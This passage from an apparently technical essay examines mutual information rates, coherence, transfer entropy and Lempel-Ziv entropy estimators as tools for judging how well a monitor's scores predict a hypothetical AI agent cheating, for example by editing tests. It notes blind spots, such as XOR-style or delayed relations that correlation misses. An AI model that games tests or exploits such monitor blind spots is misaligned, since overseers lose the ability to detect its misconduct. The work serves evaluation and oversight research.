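and dividing by L gives a rate that approaches 1 bit per step. The delay costs one bit in total, which makes no difference in the limit. Haruna and Nakajima (2011), in *Symbolic transfer entropy rate is equal to transfer entropy rate*, show that a one-step delay never changes the rate for stationary sequences with finitely many symbols, and repeating the argument covers any fixed delay.

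An evaluator can find a delay like this without information theory, by computing the correlation at a range of lags. This is easy, and it also shows how long the delay is, which the mutual information rate does not. A score that rises two steps before the cheating can have the same rate as one that rises two steps after it, but only the first can help prevent the cheating.

### A label that depends on two steps at once

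Now let Y(t) be the exclusive or (XOR) of X(t) and X(t−1), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same. In monitoring terms, a flag switches on and off at random and the agent cheats exactly when the flag changes.

| X(t−1) | X(t) | Y(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. In the two rows where X(t) is 1, Y(t) is 1 once and 0 once, and the same is true in the two rows where X(t) is 0. Knowing X(t) alone therefore doesn't help predict Y(t), and neither does knowing X(t−1) alone. The flips at other times are independent of Y(t). Every pairwise correlation and every pairwise mutual information is zero at every lag. The Y sequence on its own is indistinguishable from fair coin flips.

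But two consecutive flags determine the label. As with the late copy, each sequence has an entropy of L bits and the two together have L + 1, so the rate is again 1 bit per step.

This is consistent with the theorem that two uncorrelated yes/no variables are independent. Each single flag is independent of the label, but the theorem doesn't cover the pair X(t−1) and X(t), which has four possible values. By Herzel and Große's counting, the dependence between a four-valued variable and a yes/no label has (4 − 1)(2 − 1) = 3 free parameters. They correspond to the label's correlations with the current flag (0), with the previous flag (0), and with whether the two flags differ (1).

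An evaluator who thought to test for changes in the flag would therefore find the relation with an ordinary correlation. But there are many other patterns to test. Each non-empty set of positions in a window has a parity, which is whether an odd number of the flags in that set are on. A window of k flags has 2^k − 1 parities, so a ten-step window has 1,023. If the label is uncorrelated with all of them, it is independent of the whole window. The mutual information rate covers all these patterns without the evaluator having to list them, although it is harder to estimate from data when the patterns are longer.

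The exact cancellation depends on the flag being on half the time. If it were on in a random 30% of steps and the agent still cheated whenever it changed, the label's correlation with the current flag would be 0.37. If it were on in only 1% of steps, the correlation would be 0.70. Most safety flags are rare, so correlation would easily detect a pure XOR relation with one of them.

The mutual information rate between two sequences can also miss dependence that involves a third. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) describes two independent coin sequences whose XOR determines the next value of a third sequence. Any two of the three sequences are independent. If two monitors' scores behaved like the coin sequences and an agent cheated exactly when they disagreed, neither monitor alone would share information with the labels. An evaluator would have to treat the two scores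 as one joint sequence to detect the dependence.

### Coherence, the best linear rival

Same-step correlation is too weak a baseline for the mutual information rate. A good linear method uses the correlations at all lags together, and for Gaussian sequences it gives that rate exactly.

The method splits each sequence into oscillations of different frequencies, from slow drifts to values that alternate at every step. The power spectrum, S_xx(f) for X and S_yy(f) for Y, measures how much of a sequence's variance lies at frequency f. The cross-spectrum, S_xy(f), combines the correlations between the two sequences at all lags. The coherence is

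C(f) = |S_xy(f)|² / (S_xx(f) S_yy(f))

It lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of Y's variance at that frequency that a linear filter applied to X can account for. It plays the role that the squared correlation plays for single variables. If the two sequences are stationary and jointly Gaussian, then

i(X;Y) = −∫ log₂(1 − C(f)) df, taken from f = 0 to f = 0.5

where f is in cycles per step. *Information theoretic interpretation of frequency domain connectivity measures* (2010) credits the result to Gelfand and Yaglom in 1959, and *Mutual Information in Frequency and its Application to Measure Cross-Frequency Coupling* (2017) gives it in this form. The integral works because different frequencies of a stationary Gaussian process are independent, so each acts as a separate channel and their contributions add up. If the coherence is the same at every frequency, the formula reduces to −½ log₂(1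 − r²), the Gaussian formula for single variables.

Suppose a graded measure of severity is Y(t) = X(t) + X(t−1) + noise, where X(t) is the score at step t, and the scores and noise are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. The coherence is 0.8 for the slowest oscillations and 0 for the fastest, because adding neighbouring scores cancels anything that alternates from step to step. The formula gives a mutual information rate of 0.69 bits per step. The same-step correlation is 0.58, which corresponds to 0.29 bits. The correlation at a lag of one step is also 0.58, and the sum of the two contributions is still less than the rate.

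The formula is much less reliable for yes/no sequences:

| Relation | Same-step mutual information (bits) | Coherence formula (bits per step) | True rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sum over two steps | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late copy of coin flips | 0 | No limit | 1 |
| XOR of two flips | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Perfect monitor, cheating in bursts | 0.081 | No limit | 0.016 |

For the late copy and the perfect monitor, the coherence is 1 at every frequency, so the formula gives no finite value, although coherence does detect both relations. It does not detect the relation in the XOR example, because the correlations it combines are all zero.

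### How far the Gaussian formula can be off

Reinhardt and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula against exact rates computed with a simulation method called Path Weight Sampling. In their first system, molecules of one kind trigger the production of another kind, which then decays at random. At one setting, the formula gives 1.7 bits per unit of time, while the exact rate is about 2.6. The gap remains even with many molecules, when the fluctuations look almost perfectly Gaussian. Only the production events carry information about the input. An exact record shows which jumps were productions, but the formula uses the total fluctuations, which mix production and decay.

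In the second system, a continuous output followed its input through an S-shaped curve. The formula was accurate when the curve was shallow, but when the curve was steep, applying the formula to correlations measured from simulated data always underestimated the rate.

Nonlinearity can also affect rankings. In *Resolving the backbone of multiscale interactions through mutual information rates*, Raiola, Nicoletti and Busiello (2026) simulated small networks and estimated the rate between each pair of processes from coherence. A weak cubic nonlinearity lowered all the estimates, but the expected groups of pairs remained distinct. A steeply saturating response changed the order of the pairs. If monitors respond to behaviour in a similar way, ranking them by coherence could give the wrong order.

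The correlations at all lags also do not determine how a sequence depends on its own past. In *Probing high order dependencies with information theory*, Granero-Belinchón, Roux and colleagues (2018) built two sequences with the same distribution of values and the same correlation at every lag. They made one by applying an increasing function to a Gaussian sequence, and the other by applying a function that first discards the sign. Their spectra were therefore the same, but the mutual information between each sequence and a delayed copy of itself differed at short delays. They add that correlation still accounts for most of this mutual information, so the linear part is often the larger one.

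### A case where pairwise correlations seem to be enough

The best evidence that correlation can lose little or no information comes from neuroscience. Dettner, Münzberg and Tchumatchenko (2016), in *Temporal pairwise spike correlations fully capture single-neuron information*, argue that two correlation functions determine all the information a single neuron's spikes convey about a stimulus. One is the correlation of the spike train with itself at different lags, and the other is the correlation between spike trains recorded when the same stimulus is repeated.

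The argument uses the frequency components of a long recording. Spikes far enough apart in time are unrelated, so each component is a sum of many nearly independent contributions, and its distribution across trials approaches a bell curve. The information can then be calculated by comparing the component's variance when the stimulus changes between trials, which reflects both signal and noise, with its variance when the stimulus is repeated, which reflects only noise.

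In four models of spiking neurons, the results matched those of the standard method, which estimates the probability of every spike pattern. The standard method needed recordings at least 100 times as long and at least 100,000 times as many trials to reach the required accuracy.

The result holds only if the stimulus, the noise and the spikes are all stationary and have finite memory. It does not cover neurons that encode information in the timing of their first spike or relative to a clock signal. It also requires presenting the same stimulus repeatedly, which makes the method more powerful than coherence. In the XOR example, the same input always produces the same output, so responses to repeated inputs correlate perfectly even though input and output do not correlate at all. In the neural case, coherence between stimulus and response gives only a lower bound on the mutual information rate.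 An evaluator with a single log of scores and labels can compute coherence but cannot use the repeat-based method, because the log contains no repeats.

Dettner and colleagues present the result as exact, but it doesn't seem to hold for all stationary sequences with finite memory. For example, if the input is a sequence of fair coin flips and the output copies each flip with an independent 10% chance of error, the true rate is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53 bits per step. The output's variance is 0.25 overall and 0.09 once the input is known, so the Gaussian calculation gives ½ log₂(0.25 / 0.09) = 0.74 bits per step. The distribution of each frequency component does approach a bell curve, but there are about as many components as steps, so small departures can add up. The agreement in the four models is still good evidence that pairwise correlations can be enough for spike trains like those, but it doesn't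 show that they are enough for yes/no labels in general.

### No direction

The mutual information rate is symmetric, so it can't show whether the score precedes the behaviour or follows it. It also includes dependence from a common cause, such as a hard task that raises the score and makes cheating more likely.

Schreiber's *Measuring Information Transfer* introduced transfer entropy, which is the information that one sequence's past gives about a second sequence's next value when the second's own past is already known. It can be larger in one direction than in the other.

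Schreiber applied transfer entropy to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient with sleep apnoea. Time-delayed mutual information was almost the same in both directions, but transfer entropy was higher from heart to breath over a wide range of measurement scales. He cautioned that both signals could be responding to a common trigger.

James and colleagues object to interpreting transfer entropy as a flow of information. In one of their examples, each value of Y is the XOR of the previous values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, but the past of X alone does not help predict Y. The information comes from both pasts together, so they think it is wrong to attribute it to X. They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, which is what an evaluator needs to judge whether a score gives advance warning.

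Transfer entropy is a poor measure of detection, however. Haruna and Nakajima's analysis implies that two identical sequences have zero transfer entropy in both directions, although their mutual information rate equals their entropy rate. A monitor that flagged every cheating step as it happened, and no other steps, would therefore have a transfer entropy of zero.

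## How Lempel-Ziv estimators work

The mutual information rate is defined using the probabilities of long blocks, which an evaluator with a single log of scores and labels doesn't know. Counting how often each block occurs gives usable estimates only for short blocks. Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock (2013), in *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*, point out that there are 2^30 binary blocks of length 30, about a billion, so no realistic log contains most of them. Lempel-Ziv methods instead estimate the entropy rate from how much a sequence repeats itself, which doesn't require block probabilities.

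The electrical engineers Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced the idea in 1976 to study binary sequences. According to *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity* (2019), it later became the basis of the zip compression algorithm, and researchers have used it on brain recordings for more than 20 years. In *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Spike Trains via Lempel-Ziv Complexity* (2004), Amigó, Szczepanski and colleagues proposed it for nerve-cell activity, partly because it doesn't require knowing the probability distribution behind the signal.

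### Cutting a sequence into new phrases

A predictable sequence soon runs out of new patterns, while a random one keeps producing them. Lempel-Ziv parsing reads a sequence from left to right and ends each phrase at the first symbol that makes it new. There are two common definitions of "new". Under the 1976 rule, a phrase is new if it has not occurred anywhere earlier in the sequence, even across the boundaries between phrases. Under the incremental rule, usually called LZ78, it only has to differ from every complete phrase so far. Lesne, Blanc and Pezard (2008), in *Entropy estimation of symbolic sequences*, apply both rules to the digits 100110111001010001011:

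- 1976 rule: 1 · 0 · 01 · 101 · 1100 · 1010 · 001011 (7 phrases)
- incremental rule: 1 · 0 · 01 · 10 · 11 · 100 · 101 · 00 · 010 · 11 (10 phrases)

The two parsings separate at the fourth phrase. No earlier phrase is 10, so the incremental rule stops there. But the sequence itself began with 1 and 0, so the 1976 rule carries on to 101. The last incremental phrase repeats an earlier one only because the digits ran out. (Lesne and colleagues label the incremental rule "LZ77", a name that usually refers to a different algorithm, which searches for matches in a sliding window.)

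The number of phrases, C, gives an estimate of the entropy rate by way of compression. Each incremental phrase is an earlier phrase plus one more symbol, so a compressor can describe it with a pointer to the earlier phrase, which takes about log₂ C bits, and the extra symbol, which takes 1 bit if the sequence is binary. For a sequence of N symbols, that comes to

C(1 + log₂ C) / N bits per symbol

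For the 21 digits, the formula gives 1.27 bits per symbol with the 1976 rule and 2.06 with the incremental rule. Both values exceed 1 bit per symbol, the maximum entropy rate of a binary sequence, because in such a short sequence the pointers take more bits than they save. Even for 21 zeros in a row, where the zeros after the first add no new information, the incremental rule gives 1.02 bits per symbol because it splits them into six phrases of lengths 1 to 6. The 1976 rule splits them into two phrases, a single 0 and the remaining 20, and gives 0.19 bits per symbol.

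The estimate improves with length because new phrases have to get longer. A source with entropy rate h effectively produces only about 2^(lh) different strings of length l, even if many more are possible. When the short strings have run out, most phrases have a length l at which 2^(lh) is close to C, so l is about (log₂ C)/h. Since C phrases of this length fill the whole sequence, N is about C(log₂ C)/h, and therefore

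h ≈ C log₂ C / N

The extra C/N in the compression formula makes no difference in the limit, because it is one divided by the average phrase length.

For a stationary and ergodic source with finitely many symbols, the estimate converges to the entropy rate h. The proof for the incremental rule combines two bounds that Merhav (2025) restates in *Lempel-Ziv Complexity, Empirical Entropies, and Chain Rules*. The phrases can be used to compress the sequence to about C log₂ C bits, and no lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the estimate cannot settle below h. No lossless encoder with a fixed, finite memory can do much better than C log₂ C bits on a long sequence, but such encoders can get arbitrarily close to the entropy rate by giving short codes to common blocks. The estimate therefore cannot settle above h either.

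### Measuring matches at every position

An evaluator can measure how far the sequence repeats itself from each position, instead of counting phrases. Gao and colleagues find the longest string that starts at position i and also starts somewhere in the n symbols before it, then add 1 to its length to get the match length L. At the 16th of the 21 digits, the string 00101 has occurred before but 001011 has not, so L is 6. The last phrase under the 1976 rule has the same length. The match-length method makes the same search at every position, whether or not a phrase begins there.

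As the window n grows, L/log₂ n converges to 1/H, where H is the entropy rate, so (log₂ n)/L estimates H. A typical string of length l has a probability of about 2^(−lH). By Kac's theorem, the average wait before a string recurs is one divided by its probability, which here is about 2^(lH) steps. A search through n earlier symbols will therefore usually find the string if 2^(lH) is less than n, or equivalently if l is less than (log₂ n)/H. At the 16th digit, which has 15 digits before it, the estimate is (log₂ 15)/6 = 3.91/6 = 0.65 bits.

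A single match length fluctuates a lot, so the estimators average over many positions. They can do this in either order:

Ĥ = log₂ n / (average of L)

H̃ = average of (log₂ n / L)

Suppose the window is 64 symbols long, so log₂ n = 6, and two positions have match lengths of 3 and 12. Ĥ divides 6 by the average length, which gives 6/7.5 = 0.8 bits. H̃ divides 6 by each length and averages the results, which gives (6/3 + 6/12)/2 = 1.25 bits. H̃ is never smaller than Ĥ, by Jensen's inequality. Both estimators can also use the whole past as the window, in which case log₂ i replaces log₂ n at position i.

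The order affects which sequences the convergence theorem covers. The proof for Ĥ, the older estimator, needs the Doeblin condition, which requires that after some fixed number of steps every symbol has at least a certain positive probability, whatever happened before. The agent that cheats in bursts satisfies this, because it can switch between cheating and honest work at any step. Suppose instead that an agent strictly alternates between writing code, when it never cheats, and editing tests, when it sometimes does. This agent fails the condition, because for any number of steps ahead, some pasts make cheating impossible at that step. Without the condition, rare but extremely long matches can keep the average of L too high, and so the estimate too low.

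Gao and colleagues introduced H̃ and proved that it converges to the entropy rate for every stationary and ergodic process with finitely many values. The proof has to show that very short matches, which make log₂ n / L large, don't distort the average. Very long matches only add terms close to zero. Let R be the distance back to the previous occurrence of the first m symbols. If L = m, that string does not start anywhere in the window, so R must be more than n, and (log₂ n)/L is less than (log₂ R)/m. By Kac's theorem, the average of R is at most the number of possible strings of length m, which is 2^m for a binary sequence. The probability that (log₂ R)/m exceeds k is then at most 2^(m(1−k)), which shrinks fast enough as k grows to keep large values from distorting the average. Averages over positions therefore converge to the same limit as the individual terms. The theorem doesn't give a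 speed of convergence, so an evaluator can't use it to judge whether a particular log is long enough.

### Pairing two sequences

With a way to estimate entropy rates, an evaluator can estimate the mutual information rate in four steps:

1. Turn the scores and the labels into symbols. A yes/no label already is one, but a continuous score has to be cut into bands.
2. Pair the two symbols at each step to make one symbol from a larger alphabet. Four score bands and a yes/no label give eight possible pairs.
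3. Estimate the entropy rates of the scores, the labels and the pairs, using the same method for all three.
4. Compute H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

The pairing in the second step comes from Zozor, Ravier and Buttelli (2005), *On Lempel-Ziv complexity for multidimensional data analysis*. A related conference paper in French, Zozor's *Caractérisation de signaux spatio-temporels par complexité de Lempel-Ziv multidimensionnelle*, explains why it was needed. An earlier method parsed across all the signals at each moment, which ignores how they develop over time and always gives a complexity of 2 for two signals. Joining the signals end to end or interleaving them makes the result depend on which comes first. Pairing keeps simultaneous values together and gives the same number of phrases whichever signal comes first.

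If the sequence of pairs is stationary and ergodic, so are the two sequences that make it up. Gao and colleagues' theorem then applies to all three entropy rates, and the estimate converges to the true mutual information rate. It isn't enough for each sequence to be ergodic separately. For example, a flag and a label that both alternate between 0 and 1 can each be ergodic, but the pair is not ergodic if a coin flip at the start decides whether they are in step.

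For example, suppose X is the 21 digits above and Y is the same digits one step late, with a 0 in front. Y is then the late copy from the previous section, and the true rate is 1 bit per step if X is a sequence of fair coin flips. The letters a, b, c and d stand for the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with X first. With k possible symbols, the extra symbol in each phrase takes log₂ k bits instead of 1, so the formula becomes C(log₂ k + log₂ C)/N.

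| Sequence | Phrases under the 1976 rule | C | Estimate (bits per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 · 0 · 01 · 101 · 1100 · 1010 · 001011 | 7 | 1.269 |
| Y | 0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 0111 · 0010 · 1000 · 101 | 8 | 1.524 |
| Pairs | c · b · a · cd · bc · dd · bacb · cbaa · cbcd | 9 | 2.216 |

The estimated mutual information rate is 1.269 + 1.524 − 2.216 = 0.577 bits per step. The same-step mutual information in these digits is only 0.04 bits. The pairs need only two more phrases than X because when X repeats a pattern, Y usually repeats it too.

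An unrelated sequence gives a much lower estimate. The first 21 binary digits of π after the point are 001001000011111101101. The 1976 rule divides them into six phrases, and pairing them with X gives nine. The estimate is 1.269 + 1.024 − 2.216 = 0.077 bits. All three entropy rates are too high, but much of the error cancels in the subtraction. How well it cancels in general depends on sample size and bias, and 21 digits can only illustrate the arithmetic.

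Phrase counts obey some of the rules that entropies do, but not all. Zozor shows that the pairs always have at least as many phrases as either sequence alone. But he also gives two short sequences for which the number of phrases in X plus the number in Y, minus the number in the pairs, is −1, whereas true mutual information is never negative. The pairs can also have as many phrases as X even when X doesn't determine Y. He tested the method on heart recordings, making one yes/no signal from the high peaks and another from the low ones. The complexity of the high-peak signal was much the same for a normal heartbeat and an irregular one, but the joint complexity of the two signals clearly differed. He calls this a first sketch, and the comparison mainly uses one recording of each kind.

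### A test on share prices

*Mutual Information Rate-Based Networks in Financial Markets* (Fiedor, 2014) applied the whole procedure to daily price changes of 15 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange from 2009 to 2012. Fiedor sorted the changes into 4 or 10 bands with equal numbers of days, estimated the entropy rates from match lengths, and linked companies with high mutual information rates into a network. He then compared this network with one built from ordinary correlations.

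The networks differed greatly in which companies were central. Across the 15 companies, the centrality scores from the two methods had a correlation of −0.19 with 4 bands and 0.22 with 10. Fiedor attributes the difference to nonlinear dependence, which only the mutual information rate can detect. That is possible, but estimation error could also have rearranged the links, and nobody knows the true network. Ten bands give 100 possible pairs, and the data covered only about 1,000 trading days. In the simplest 10-band network, every company had almost the same centrality, between 0.065 and 0.068, so the correlation of 0.22 reflects tiny differences. Fiedor thinks four bands work better and advises against using the method with fewer than 500 data points.

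### Conditional complexity and the chain rule

An evaluator may prefer to measure how much uncertainty about the labels remains once the scores are known. For entropy, this leads to the same mutual information because of the chain rule, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X).

Zozor defines conditional complexity as the number of phrases in the pairs minus the number in one sequence, so the chain rule holds by definition. Ziv's earlier definition corresponds to an actual compression method, but the chain rule has to be proved for it.

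Merhav uses an example of Ziv's with six steps. Let x = 010101 and y = 010001. The incremental rule cuts the pairs into four phrases:

- x: 0 · 1 · 01 · 01
- y: 0 · 1 · 00 · 01

Someone who has x and knows where the phrases end can work out y, except where the same x phrase is paired with more than one y phrase. Here that happens only with 01, which is paired with both 00 and 01. An x phrase that appears c times in the parsing of the pairs contributes c log₂ c bits, so the conditional complexity is (2 log₂ 2)/6 = 0.33 bits per step. Alone, x has three different phrases and a complexity of (3 log₂ 3)/6 = 0.79 bits. The sum is 1.13 bits, but the joint complexity is (4 log₂ 4)/6 = 1.33 bits, so the chain rule fails for these six steps and the two formulas for mutual information disagree. Since y has a complexity of 1.33 bits, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y) gives 0.79 bits and H(Y) − H(Y|X) gives 1.00.

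An earlier paper by Merhav had shown that the chain rule holds in the limit of infinitely long sequences. It came up in a study of how far one can compress two sequences separately and still decompress them together. The 2025 paper proves a version for finite sequences, with explicit error terms. It cuts the sequences into blocks, restarts the parsing in each block and averages the results, as a practical compressor has to do to keep its memory from growing without limit. The average joint complexity over blocks of length k is then, up to small errors,

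- at most the average of complexity of x plus complexity of y given x, over much shorter blocks
- at least the same average over much longer blocks

As all the block lengths grow, the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero. This holds for any pair of sequences, whether or not a random process produced them. An evaluator could therefore define the information shared by a single score log and its label log as how much the scores help to compress the labels.

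The errors are small only if each block length is enormous compared with the next, and the proof of the upper bound also needs an intermediate length m, much greater than the shorter block lengths and much less than k. For two yes/no sequences with a joint rate of 1 bit per step and m = 10, one of the error terms falls to 0.1 bits only when a block contains about 2^420 phrases. Real sequences may well come close to the chain rule much sooner than the bounds guarantee, but the theorem can't be used to confirm this for any log an evaluator could collect.

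### Transfer entropy from Lempel-Ziv parsing

The mutual information rate is the same whether the score leads or follows, so the chain rule does not help with direction. Restrepo, Mateos and Schlotthauer (2019) tried to estimate transfer entropy by the same kind of parsing in *Transfer Entropy Rate Through Lempel-Ziv Complexity*. To measure the transfer from a source to a target, they reduced both signals to 0s and 1s. At each step, they combined the last m values of the source, the last m values of the target and the target's current value into one large symbol. They then subtracted the entropy rate of these symbols from that of similar symbols without the source.

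The alphabet has 2^(2m+1) symbols, which is 2,048 for m = 5 and 32,768 for m = 7. To correct for errors from limited data, the method repeats the calculation on surrogate data in which the source's past values are redrawn at random. The final measure is the corrected value for one direction minus the corrected value for the other, so its sign should show which signal drives the other.

They tested it on three pairs of simulated chaotic systems in which one system drove the other, with 200 runs at each coupling strength and up to 10,000 data points. In two of the pairs, the measure was close to zero without coupling, rose with the correct sign as the coupling strengthened, and returned to zero when the systems synchronised. Two established estimators behaved similarly on one of these pairs. In the third pair, a Lorenz system driven by a Rössler system, the measure was positive even without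 coupling.

The derivation mistakenly treats the conditional entropy rate of the target given the source as equal to the joint entropy rate of the two. For two independent sequences of fair coin flips, the conditional rate is 1 bit and the joint rate is 2 bits. The surrogates don't correct this error. Successive symbols overlap, so with unlimited data their entropy rate equals the joint rate of the two signals, which is the same for both directions. The joint rate therefore cancels when the final measure subtracts one direction from the other, leaving only quantities that depend on each signal separately.

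Suppose X is a sequence of coin flips and Y alternates between 0 and 1, independently of X. With m = 5 and a lag of one step, the measure tends to −2 bits, which would indicate that information flows from X to Y. The false coupling in the Rössler-Lorenz pair could arise for a similar reason, since the two systems differ in complexity. In the other two pairs, the systems are nearly or exactly alike when uncoupled, so a measure of how they differ would also start near zero.

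### Differences between programs

Programs that compute "Lempel-Ziv complexity" use different parsing rules and formulas. One example is syntropy, a Python library with functions for the entropy rate, mutual information rate and conditional entropy rate. Its documentation describes the method as the classic Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. In the code, each new phrase starts with the last symbol of the previous one, so neighbouring phrases overlap. A hand trace of the code on the 21 digits gives 12 dictionary entries. The library also omits the "1 +" from the formula, which a code comment says is for consistency with other work. Lesne and colleagues mention a third formula, which replaces log₂ C with log₂ N.

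| Parsing of the 21 digits | C | C log₂ C / N | C(1 + log₂ C) / N | C log₂ N / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 rule | 7 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| Incremental rule | 10 | 1.58 | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| syntropy's overlapping phrases | 12 | 2.05 | 2.62 | 2.51 |

The formulas all have the same limit, but for this sequence the estimates range from 0.94 to 2.62 bits. Removing the term for the extra symbol also raises the mutual information estimates, from 0.577 to 0.720 bits for the late copy and from 0.077 to 0.316 bits for the unrelated digits of π. Removing it lowers all three entropy rates, but the joint rate falls most because the pairs come from a larger alphabet.

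Match-length estimators vary too. Fiedor searches the whole past at each position, as Gao and colleagues do with their growing window, but uses log₂ n throughout instead of log₂ i. Early positions have little past to search, so their matches are short, and a fixed log₂ n does not correct for this. If match lengths followed the theory exactly, the estimated entropy rate for a sequence of 1,000 symbols would be about 17% too high.

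## How far Lempel-Ziv estimates can be trusted

Lempel-Ziv estimates converge to the true entropy rate, but very slowly. Gao and colleagues put the bias of the match-length estimators (their average error over many samples) at roughly 1/log n for a window of n symbols. Halving the bias therefore requires squaring the window, for example from 1,000 symbols to a million. The random scatter between samples shrinks much faster, halving when the estimator averages over four times as many positions.

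### Errors that do not cancel

A mutual information rate combines three of these biased estimates, H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and their errors usually don't cancel.

Fair coin flips make a good test because their average match lengths are easy to work out. For one sequence of flips, the average is about log₂ n + 1.33. Pairing two independent sequences gives four equally likely symbols, and the average falls to about ½ log₂ n + 0.92. If the second sequence is instead a copy of the first that arrives one step late, the average for the pairs is about log₂ n + 0.33. The estimator Ĥ, which divides log₂ n by the average match length, then gives these values:

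| Quantity (bits per step) | Window of 1,000 | Window of 1,000,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate of one sequence | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Joint entropy rate, independent sequences | 1.69 | 1.83 | 2 |
| Mutual information rate, independent sequences | 0.075 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Joint entropy rate, late copy | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Mutual information rate, late copy | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1 |

With a window of 1,000 symbols, two unrelated sequences seem to share 0.075 bits per step. That is nearly as much as a perfect monitor could provide about a behaviour that occurs in 1% of steps (0.081 bits per step). Increasing the window to a million symbols removes less than half of the error.

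Lempel-Ziv estimates of the mutual information rate exaggerate weak dependence and understate strong dependence, because the errors in the entropy rates grow faster than the rates themselves and so don't cancel. If the match length averages (log₂ n)/H + c, then Ĥ is too low by about cH²/log₂ n. The mutual information rate is the sum of the two separate entropy rates minus the joint rate. When the sequences are independent, the joint rate equals that sum, so its shortfall is larger than the other two combined and the estimate is too high. When one sequence is a late copy of the other, the joint rate is no higher than either separate rate, so its shortfall is smaller than the other two combined and the estimate is too low.

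Other Lempel-Ziv formulas can err in the opposite direction. Von Wegner, Wiemers and colleagues studied recordings of the brain's electrical activity, reduced to sequences of four recurring patterns, in *Complexity Measures for EEG Microstate Sequences* (2023). On simulated sequences with similar statistics, estimates from phrase counts under the 1976 rule approached the true entropy rate from above, while estimates from block frequencies approached it from below. The two estimates differed by 0.073 bits per symbol in sequences of roughly 7,000 to 10,000 symbols and by 0.03 at 30,000. These gaps are small compared with an entropy rate of 1.3 bits, but the information that a monitor provides about a rare behaviour could be smaller than either.

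When an estimator overestimates entropy rates, and the joint rate most of all, the mutual information rate comes out too low and can be negative. Fiedor acknowledges that this can happen in finite samples. *Entropy production and Kullback-Leibler divergence between stationary trajectories of discrete systems* (2012) describes the same problem in a related estimator, which uses Lempel-Ziv parsing to measure how far the statistics of two sequences diverge. Its estimates can be negative when the true divergence is small, because it combines two kinds of parsing. An evaluator can easily recognise a negative value as an error, but can't tell from an estimate of 0.075 bits alone that the true value is zero.

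### Simulations with a million symbols

Gao and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated binary sequences with known entropy rates. These included the two match-length estimators, Ĥ and H̃ (which averages log₂ n / L over positions), a plug-in estimator that counts blocks of 20 symbols, and context-tree weighting. The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true entropy rate, for sequences of a million symbols.

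| Type of sequence | Plug-in | Ĥ | H̃ | Context-tree weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | −0.1 | −14.5 | +10.0 | +0.04 |
| Memory of 1 step | −0.8 | −10.4 | +0.7 | +0.02 |
| Memory of 2 steps | +1.7 | −5.3 | −1.6 | +0.02 |
| Memory of 10 steps | +10.0 | −2.7 | +6.2 | +0.8 |
| Slow drift between three hidden rates | +3.7 | −43.4 | +11.5 | +2.5 |
| Bursts with long gaps between them | +34.4 | −50.6 | +85.6 | +3.6 |

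The independent draws have an entropy of 0.1414 bits, the same as a flag that a monitor raises in 2% of steps. For these draws, Ĥ was too low by 0.020 bits and H̃ was too high by 0.014. The flag in the 10,000-step table provided only 0.041 bits about cheating, so an error of that size in just one of the three entropies could be as large as half that figure. The sequences in the last row most resemble an agent that cheats rarely but persistently. About 0.4% of their symbols were 1s, which came in clusters, and both match-length estimators were badly wrong, in opposite directions.

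The bias of both estimators exceeded their standard error on every type of sequence in the table. On the independent draws, Ĥ had a standard error of only 0.8%, and its bias was about 19 times as large. Gao and colleagues describe how to estimate the standard error of the fixed-window versions from a single log by resampling blocks of match lengths. But the standard error measures only scatter, so an interval built from it can be narrow and still almost never contain the true rate.

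Changing how the estimator divides the data barely reduces its bias. In one test on independent draws with a true entropy of 0.811 bits, Gao and colleagues split a million symbols between the window and the positions where they measured matches. An even split gave a bias of −0.060 bits and a standard error of 0.001. Giving nearly all the data to the window reduced the bias only to −0.056, while the standard error rose to 0.057.

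### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting also comes from data compression, but it predicts symbols instead of searching for repeats. It estimates the probability of the next symbol from what followed earlier occurrences of the same context, meaning the last few symbols. Choosing the context length is difficult because short contexts miss longer patterns, while long ones have few earlier occurrences to learn from. A context tree specifies how many symbols to use, and that number can depend on what the symbols are. For example, the last symbol may be enough when it is a 1, but the last three may be needed when it is a 0. The method calculates the probability that each possible tree assigns to the whole sequence, then averages these probabilities, giving small trees more weight. There are too many trees to list, but the algorithm computes the exact average in time proportional to the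 length of the sequence. The estimated entropy rate is −log₂ of that average probability, divided by the sequence length n.

If the true source is a binary tree with S contexts, the estimate is too high on average by at most about

(S log₂ n) / 2n + (3S + 1)/n

The agent that cheats in bursts has two contexts, because only its previous step matters. With 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.002 bits and the true entropy rate is 0.016 bits. An error of order (log n)/n is much smaller than one of order 1/log n, and Gao and colleagues found context-tree weighting the most accurate method overall. But match lengths seemed to do better on small samples with a memory of 10 steps, and an estimator designed for bursty sequences sometimes did better on those sequences.

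These simulations all used single binary sequences, but a mutual information rate also needs the joint sequence. *Truly Bayesian Entropy Estimation* (2022) notes that the bias of context-tree weighting is always positive. Each learned probability adds about (log₂ n)/(2n) bits for a sequence of n steps. Suppose an evaluator uses four score bands and a yes/no label, and each score-label pair depends only on the previous one. The joint sequence then has 56 free probabilities (8 contexts with 7 each), compared with 12 for a score sequence and 2 for a label sequence with the same memory length. With 10,000 steps, the estimated mutual information rate would be roughly 0.03 bits too low. An underestimate is the more cautious error, but it could hide a weak signal about a rare behaviour.

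### Short logs

Few agent runs have a million steps. Lesne and colleagues studied sequences of at most 1,000 symbols and found that the number of symbols overstates how much data there is. When a sequence is predictable, most new symbols add little, so they replace the length N with an effective length:

N_eff = N h / ln k

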